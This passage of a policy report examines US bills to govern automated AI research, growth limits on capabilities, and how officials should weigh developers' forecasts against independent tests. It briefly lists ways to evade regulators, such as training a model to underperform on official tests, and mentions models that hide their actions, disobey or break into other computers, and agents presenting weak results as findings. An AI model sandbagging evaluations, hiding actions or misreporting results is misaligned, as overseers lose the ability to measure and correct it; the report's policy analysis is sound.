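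The SAFE AI Act addresses internal use more directly, because evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it internally or externally. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability provision could have made OpenAI pay for the damage to Hugging Face but, like Hawley's liability proposal, would do little about research inside a lab.

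Jacobs called the draft bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws and said it would include civil penalties. It would also let the government use emergency powers against models that posed a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Maloy liked that Utah could still set its own safeguards. She is the draft's only Republican sponsor, and the draft is the only one of the three proposals with support from both parties. Obernolte, who led the first FRONTIER Act, has not signed on to Trahan's new version.

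Government testers answer to the administration in power, so private testers would be more independent of the president. But private testers would be less independent of the AI companies, because a conflict of interest arises when companies pay their auditors.

There are only about five frontier developers, so a government team might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggested this about a different proposal.

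### How a limit on growth could work

The SAFE AI Act draft would let CAISI (now CAISSI) require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that the draft could in effect ban fully automated AI research, since full automation would leave no human researchers to provide the oversight.

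A limit would apply only if the agency chose to use this power. The draft also has companies "specify" the bounds they must keep to. A company might therefore propose a generous limit for itself, and the strictness of the rule would depend on CAISI's willingness to reject it.

To limit growth in capabilities, CAISI would first need a number to track. It could use METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR's long-term trend is that this length doubles roughly every seven months, which means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If it doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold a year. CAISI could, for instance, set the limit at fourfold a year, somewhat above the long-term trend.

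Measurement error would make such a limit hard to enforce over short periods. A limit of fourfold a year would allow a company to improve its models by a factor of about 1.4 in three months. But if each measurement could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, two bad measurements could make an unchanged model seem 2.25 times better, or make a threefold improvement look like one of only 1.3. The errors would matter much less over a full year, but by then a company could have broken the limit months earlier and used the better model to build another.

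Companies could get around a fixed threshold for each new model by splitting one large improvement into many small ones. This wouldn't work against a growth limit, because the regulator would measure their combined effect over a year.

Companies would have other ways around it. They could train a model to do badly on the official test, or leave out software tools that make it more useful. They could build a specialized model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at everything CAISI measured. They could also run ten times as many copies of the same model, which would speed up research without changing any one copy's score. A company that expected a limit would also have reason to progress as much as it could before the rules took effect, so that its growth started from a higher level.

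Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, because chip purchases and electricity use are recorded. But automated research may let a company get more from the same chips. If a developer doubles its computing power in a year and better algorithms make each chip three times as productive, its effective computing power grows sixfold. If automated research makes each chip nine times as productive instead, effective computing power grows 18-fold with the same number of chips. A limit on inputs would slow the work but could miss the acceleration that the companies predict.

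CAISI would have to define which work needs human oversight, even though an oversight rule doesn't require anyone to measure progress. Ben Lorica, a technology writer who puts low odds on an AI catastrophe and is cautious about new regulation, asked whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and selects the best results. Without a clear definition, he wasn't sure what a ban would prohibit (*Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026)).

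CAISI could avoid part of this problem by naming decisions that people must make, such as starting a large training run or approving changes to the safety tests. A company might then have an employee approve everything without careful review. The word "meaningful" gives CAISI grounds to object to this, and planting flaws, as Apollo Research proposed, could show whether the employee catches them.

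Lorica thought it more practical, at least in principle, to make companies evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor. He asked who would set the criteria and decide whether the model had met them; under the SAFE AI Act, the government would do both.

### The 18-month delay

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it and Trump signed it on 3 January 2027, the first day of the new Congress, its main rules would not apply until July 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement could come even earlier, and Kokotajlo put the chance of fully automated research by the end of 2028 at about 50%.

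AI could also change a great deal while the agency prepared. The length of tasks AI can complete would grow about sixfold in 18 months if it kept doubling every seven months, and about 23-fold if it doubled every four months. Standards that officials started writing in the first month might be out of date before any company had to meet them.

The delay matters less if the forecasts are wrong, and a new agency needs time to hire evaluators and write workable rules. But Congress could give parts of the act different starting dates. Companies already collect figures on how much of their research AI does, so they could report those within weeks. The reports would also help CAISI decide whether it needed a growth limit and where to set it.

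The Commerce secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, which closes some of the gap. But for much of the first 18 months, the secretary might have the power to stop a dangerous model without the evaluators who could tell him it was dangerous. "Immediate danger" is also a difficult standard for automated research because the danger comes mostly from later systems, as was true of "demonstrable risks" in 2025.

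### The case against the bills

Opponents' most serious worry is that limits would hold back American companies but not Chinese ones. If American developers were 12 months ahead and a limit halved their speed while Chinese developers continued as before, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear in two years.

That is a strong argument against a low limit, but a limit set a little above the recent rate of progress would slow American companies only if they accelerated. Such a limit would impose almost no burden beyond the testing if skeptics are right that automation will add little speed. If the companies are right, it would begin to restrict them when their research started to advance faster than anyone could check it. Chinese developers might accelerate at the same time, which would shrink the American lead, so officials would need to be able to change the limit quickly.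 Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could do that without waiting for Congress.

The direct cost of testing would probably be small compared with what frontier developers spend on chips, but waiting for approval could be expensive. The Institute for Security and Technology discussed a framework in which developers could release a model if government testers missed their deadline. An understaffed agency would then be unable to enforce the testing requirement. Without a deadline, developers and their customers would have to wait for the agency. Congress can reduce both problems by paying for enough testers.

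Regulation could also protect the largest companies from competition, since they can most easily afford auditors and lawyers. The first FRONTIER Act addressed this by scaling its requirements to a developer's size, and a growth limit could exempt smaller companies for the same reason. Without an exemption, the limit could also keep the leaders ahead, because a company that is behind has to improve faster than the leader to catch up. CAISI could avoid this by applying the limit only to models at or near the frontier.

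Lorica would instead use existing laws to govern AI in each industry. This works well for many products, since a medical regulator knows what a diagnostic tool has to do. But AI research takes place inside the company developing the AI, before there is a product, so no industry's regulator is likely to be watching it.

### The new Congress and a joint committee

Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will control the new Congress. But Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

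Several committees may claim jurisdiction over any AI bill. Beyer said the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still working on the text with the "committees of jurisdiction", and in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee had released a separate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants Congress to create a joint select committee, a temporary body with members from both chambers. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the think tank calls the potential threat from automated AI research serious and urgent enough for Congress to "act decisively".

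Such a committee could spend months on one subject instead of giving each member five minutes at an occasional hearing. If Congress gave it subpoena power, it could also demand internal records that show how much research AI does and how often people have to correct it.

But a joint select committee can also fail. In 2011, one with twelve members had about three months to agree on a plan to reduce the federal deficit. They could not agree, even though Congress had promised them a quick vote without amendments and had arranged automatic spending cuts if they failed. A committee on automated research might agree more easily on a duty to report than on a limit on the speed of research, since members who doubt the forecasts would also learn from the reports.

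## How a government should weigh a claim from an interested developer

Congress will have to pass or reject these bills while most of the evidence about automated research still comes from companies that gain when people believe it. Officials therefore have good reason to check what a company says. But the company's interest doesn't make its claim false, and officials can't infer from it whether the company is more likely to overstate or understate its progress, because developers also have reasons to understate it.

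### Why companies might overstate or understate

Investors will pay more for a company that is about to automate its own research than for one that only has a good coding tool. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One of them, a startup founder, said the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". More skeptical interviewees said companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they answer to investors, whereas academics answer to reviewers.

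A bold forecast also attracts researchers who want to be present for the breakthrough. This can bias opinion within a company even if everyone there is honest. People at the labs told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the labs, so a poll of a lab's staff will probably show more confidence than a poll of the whole field.

Forecasts can influence the rules as well. A company that convinces Congress that powerful AI is a year away may get faster permits for power plants, tighter controls on its Chinese rivals or safety requirements that smaller competitors can't afford.

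A company also has reasons to understate the same forecast. The forecast could bring rules the company doesn't want, a record that executives knew about a danger could help someone who sues, and a precise account of how AI speeds up research could help a rival copy the method. These pressures are strongest in a risk report, where the company has to explain why it is safe to continue. METR judged in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

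Anthropic's next risk report, in August, shows how slightly a developer can shade a public claim. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

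The public wording was accurate, and the numerical difference is trivial, but few readers would have guessed that the company thought the figure might already be above two. A month later, in an essay asking the industry to slow down, Amodei wrote that AI was advancing "drastically faster". Anthropic sounded calm when assessing its own risks and alarmed when arguing for a policy, so an official who read only one of the two documents would have got a skewed impression.

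### What developers know that outsiders don't

Ignoring the companies would also be a mistake, because they can see unreleased models, failed experiments and how their researchers use computing power. The blogger Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration is much clearer when the internal models are included.

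Many careful outsiders underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and before METR's team looked inside Anthropic, it did not expect substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz pointed out that people with inside information had been saying for months that progress was fast. The insiders were right about this, which counts against assuming that they always exaggerate, but it doesn't validate their dates for full automation.

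Academics have their own reasons to play down the possibility of an intelligence explosion. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a frontier company thought academics feared losing funding if they discussed it. An official who discounts the companies' confidence because of their financial interest should also consider that academics' skepticism may partly reflect fear of professional embarrassment.

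### When a warning deserves more trust

People usually give extra weight to a statement that hurts the person making it. A company that calls its own product dangerous may frighten customers and invite regulation, so it has less reason to make that claim if it isn't true.

The usual reply is that these warnings are also advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very powerful. Sacks and the Fudan analysts made versions of this argument. Mike Masnick of Techdirt thought Anthropic's warning about Mythos probably fell somewhere between "the greatest marketing hype ever" and an appropriate level of caution. People in the industry had told him the model was useful but not magical.

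The reply is stronger against the parts of a warning that describe a model's abilities than against the parts that admit its faults. Customers want a powerful model, so a company gains by exaggerating what its model can do. But customers don't want a model that disobeys, hides its actions or breaks into other companies' computers. Admitting such faults probably hurts a developer more than the publicity helps, unless the faults were about to become public anyway.

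A company's actions are better evidence than its words when they require a sacrifice, such as delaying a model or letting outsiders publish embarrassing findings, because a company that only predicts danger may lose nothing. An official should still check how large the sacrifice was. For example, Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay.

### How much a claim should change an official's mind

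Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It compares how often the evidence would appear if the belief were true with how often it would appear if the belief were false. If *H* is the belief and *E* is the evidence, then

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / [P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) + P(*E* | not *H*) × P(not *H*)]

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will fully automate its research within two years, and the company then announces that it will. Suppose also that companies like this one would make the announcement 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because the announcement pleases investors either way.

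In a hypothetical group of 100 such companies, full automation is coming at 20, and 18 of those announce it. Of the other 80, 48 also announce it, though it isn't coming there. Only 18 of the 66 announcements are correct, so an announcement should raise the official's belief from 20% to only 27%.

An independent test can change an official's belief much more than a developer's own claim can. If 20 of 100 companies are close to full automation, and they pass the test 60% of the time while the other 80 pass it 10% of the time, 12 of the first group and eight of the second will pass. A pass therefore raises the official's belief that a company is close from 20% to 60%.

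| Illustrative evidence, starting from a belief of 20% | Chance of seeing it if true | Chance of seeing it if false | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company forecasts full automation | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| The company gives a warning that would be costly if false | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| The same warning, if it also works as advertising | 50% | 40% | 24% |
| The company passes an independent test | 60% | 10% | 60% |

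The two middle rows show that the argument about advertising depends on how often a company would warn the public when there is no real danger. Skeptics and believers can disagree about that even if they agree that the company would probably warn the public about a real danger.

Silence can be informative too. In the example, 34 of the 100 companies make no announcement, and full automation is coming at two of those 34. If a company that normally talks about its progress went quiet, the official's belief that full automation is coming there would fall to about 6%. The percentages would no longer apply if the company had started hiding its progress.

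Statements from more executives strengthen the case only if the executives have separate evidence. Three independent announcements of this quality would raise the official's belief to about 46%. But if all three companies would make the announcement for the same reason, whatever was happening in their labs, the second and third add almost no evidence. The European Commission had this problem when it cited three company chiefs for von der Leyen's forecast.

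### When preparation is worth the cost

An official doesn't have to believe a forecast to act on it. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a sudden acceleration would do $100 billion of damage to an unprepared country, and that a testing center and a reporting rule would cost $100 million and prevent $10 billion of that damage. They would be worth their cost if the chance of the acceleration were above 1%.

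A temporary halt to frontier training might cost $20 billion and prevent $50 billion in damage, half the total. It would be worthwhile only if the official's probability estimate were above 40%. The company's announcement raised that estimate from 20% to 27%, which would justify preparing but not halting. A passed test would raise it to 60%, which would justify both.

These figures also give a rough value for the test itself. An official who starts from 20% would not order a halt without more evidence. The company has a one-in-five chance of passing the test, and if it passes, a halt would be worth $10 billion more than it costs. The test is therefore worth up to $2 billion before anyone knows the result.

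But false alarms are expensive. In the example, eight of the 20 companies that pass the test are not close to full automation, and halting them would waste $20 billion. If the official had started from a 2% chance that a company was close, instead of 20%, about nine out of ten passes would be false alarms. A government that tests every few months for something unlikely should repeat the test after a pass before it orders a halt.

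A false alarm can also delay useful medicines and software, give a less careful rival time to catch up, and leave in place powers that a later government misuses. And it makes the next warning less believable, an effect that a cautious official could easily overlook.

The results depend heavily on the assumed damage. If the damage were $10 trillion, the halt would be worth its cost even if the chance of acceleration were just 0.4%. People who fear extinction would say that even $10 trillion is too low, and they may be right that no sensible budget covers such a loss. But they also have to show that the halt would work, because it might prevent none of the damage if another developer took the lead.

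### Tests of whether AI can do research

Critics and supporters of the companies can both cite independent evidence from 2026. One of the best tests examined whether models can do the parts of research that need originality and judgment.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues noted in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that most tests of automated AI research measure how well agents can improve their score on a fixed metric, and that agents have already beaten experts on some of these tests. A good score doesn't show that an agent can choose what to investigate or recognize that an approach has failed.

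For their own test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a less clearly defined job. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing credits and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

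The agents did all the engineering without help, but neither paper came close to acceptance, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with ideas much like the human authors', then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. When AI reviewers criticized the work, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

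Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kapoor and another coauthor, Arvind Narayanan, were already known for doubting predictions of sudden change. But Kirgis and colleagues published much of their material so that others could judge it, and when they repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same failures. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since surpassed.

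These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's experiment, in which agents easily outperformed two human researchers on an open problem in AI safety. A likely explanation is that people had picked a suitable problem for Anthropic's agents and given them a score to improve. Some problems can be solved with many quick experiments while others need a new idea, and nobody knows how much of AI research is of each kind.

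### Evidence that progress has sped up

METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), instead measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving while people and AI worked together. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing and benchmark scores. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people on the project for 11 weeks and interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

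METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

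When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. An official would want to know which reason is correct before applying the higher estimate to the whole industry.

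Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

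METR's findings are compatible with the failed research papers, because agents that can't produce a good paper alone can still write code, fix bugs and run experiments for people who choose the direction. The main disagreement is over whether models will soon acquire the judgment they lack, and whether research will keep accelerating if they don't.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

Semafor reported survey figures suggesting widespread concern about automated AI research. The figures come from interviews that Field and colleagues held with 25 people. But the team had invited 182 people, and those who agreed to talk for 40 to 60 minutes were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations and professional networks.

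The split between the companies and academia is more informative than the totals. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. This could be because insiders know more, because confident people join the labs, or because each group repeats what its colleagues believe, and 25 interviews can't distinguish between these explanations. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, so they don't reflect evidence from 2026.

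The interviewees agreed more about policy. Almost all of them favored more transparency, though they disagreed about red lines, which are limits that would trigger a strong response. One forecaster said the trouble with red lines is that the more concretely a government defines one, the less closely it matches the danger the government cares about.

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks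 before 2028.

In August, Kokotajlo, the most confident of the forecasters, had given the automated researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that month that their timelines had barely changed. METR's report was the biggest reason for the November revision. The forecasters calculated from it that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given that result less than a 4% chance.

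Attributing 80% of METR's extra 0.9 to AI gives roughly the figure of 1.7. The same calculation with METR's estimate for all developers gives only about 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected. A result so unlikely under a model might mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement was off. The forecasters acknowledged that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions.

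They supported the date with several other methods. One extrapolated the recent trend in models' research judgment and gave July or September 2027. Another extrapolated employees' reports of how much AI helped them and gave mid-2028. A third extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude does and gave late 2027. These results agree fairly well, but the methods draw heavily on data from the same company, so the agreement is much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

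The forecasters have no AI models to sell, though they do campaign for a slowdown. They have also publicly checked their own record, which few executives do. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had overestimated progress in 2025, and then its acceleration in 2026 surprised them.

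The failed research papers are a reason to be less confident than the forecasters about open-ended research. They don't refute the forecast, since models that failed in July could succeed a year later. The most important difference for policy is that the papers came from models people have already tried, while the 2027 date assumes that several trends with short histories will continue.

### The Institute for Progress's advice

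The Institute for Progress, a think tank, tried to turn this mixed evidence into policy soon after the AI employees asked for help with pacing. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published on 6 August, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) separated the employees' statement into three claims and judged each one.

They found empirical support for the claim that companies were close to fully automating AI research, but considered it uncertain. They cited the growing length of tasks AI could complete, Anthropic's experiments, and a simple METR model that predicted more than 99% of AI research tasks would be automated by 2032. They also noted that, as of August, Epoch AI's index had shown no recent acceleration. METR's later work on unreleased models partly addresses this point.

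They thought the claim that automation would bring serious risks was plausible but hard to measure. They examined the risks of attacks that leave defenders too little time to prepare, loss of control over AI, and a growing concentration of power in one company. They were also unwilling to endorse pacing in general, because the word could cover many policies, including some that might help and some that could delay cures for diseases and economic growth.

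One proposal is for the government to identify the kinds of automated research most likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move computing power and researchers into safety work, protecting society or making existing AI more widely used. Under this proposal, AI capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today.

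Fist and colleagues did not propose specific thresholds but wanted CAISI to develop them with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. This avoids choosing a number before anyone understands the risk, but it leaves the hardest decision open. The companies that know most about where a threshold should go also have the most to gain from a high one.

The Institute for Progress chose its 23 recommendations partly because they would cost little or bring other benefits even if the forecasts were wrong. It wanted at least $84 million a year for CAISI, whose staff could work inside the companies and advise senior officials directly. It also recommended better intelligence on Chinese AI, stronger defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats, and tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them. It wanted the government and industry to develop ways to check compliance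 with an international agreement, including a data center that inspectors could fully verify.

In the illustrative calculation, a budget of that size could be worthwhile even if the probability is very low. Export controls are harder to justify as an inexpensive precaution because they reduce American companies' sales and could make China less willing to cooperate.

The think tank wanted Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, to report incidents and to protect whistleblowers. But it recommended only voluntary publication of data on how far automation had gone, including indicators like those from CSET's workshop. This is a weakness because a company could keep choosing which figures to publish.

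### Dean Ball's case for private verification

Dean Ball also wrote in Hyperdimensional in February 2026 that policymakers should take automated research seriously without assuming the most dramatic outcome. Even in his cautious scenario, noticeably better models would arrive every one or two months instead of every three or four. In his extreme scenario, AI would reach something like superintelligence within a few months to two years after automated research began in earnest.

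Ball disagreed with people who wanted standards right away. He doubted that officials could write good ones and thought bad ones would probably make safety worse. He preferred to leave the details to the labs for the time being, subject to private verification. He estimated that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of their revenue on average, so verification need not be ruinously expensive. Even if Congress did nothing, an insurer could require verification before covering a lab.

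The Institute for Progress wanted more of the expertise inside the government, while Ball thought private organizations would find it easier to hire specialists and adopt new tools. Both wanted outsiders to check the companies, and neither asked for detailed technical standards right away. Ball admitted that his verifiers could become too friendly with the industry, treat their checks as a formality, or cost so much that new companies could not compete.

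As METR's redacted report shows, private verifiers may also be unable to publish their best evidence. They would be more useful to a government if they could show officials what they had to withhold from the public. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested instead that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed the idea.

### Checks an official could apply

An official can start by asking what the company expects to happen, by what date and with what probability. The claim often turns out to be weaker than it first seemed. The Institute for Progress described OpenAI's leaders as "estimating" full automation by 2028, but Altman had set a goal of having an automated researcher by then. Amodei wrote in January that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its next generation autonomously, but "may" could mean a probability of 10% or 60%.

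The official should then compare what the company tells different audiences. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. The Decoder reported that Sol did this on its own from a fairly vague prompt. Yet Kirgis and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's 81-page safety document didn't mention this work. The omission may have an innocent explanation, but the official should ask for it, along with any private estimates that differ from the published ones.

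A government can better judge an impressive result if it knows how many attempts there were. If a company submitted 20 weak AI-written papers to conferences and each had a 10% chance of acceptance, the company would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance to announce. Conference reviews are unreliable enough for this to matter. When one leading conference had two committees review the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

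When several sources agree, an official should find out where each got its information. A forecast from a nonprofit, a warning from a blogger and a question from a senator may all rely on the same chart from Anthropic. A new test on a problem the company did not choose would add more evidence than the opinion of another expert who had read that chart.

Officials should also match their response to the strength of the evidence. A proposal that would be a mistake if the company were wrong needs better evidence than the company's word.

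Finally, someone in the government should record the forecasts and grade them when they come due. Companies could add short-term predictions, such as what share of a specified set of research tasks their models will complete without help in six months. An official could then learn, well before March 2028, which companies tend to exaggerate and which tend to understate.
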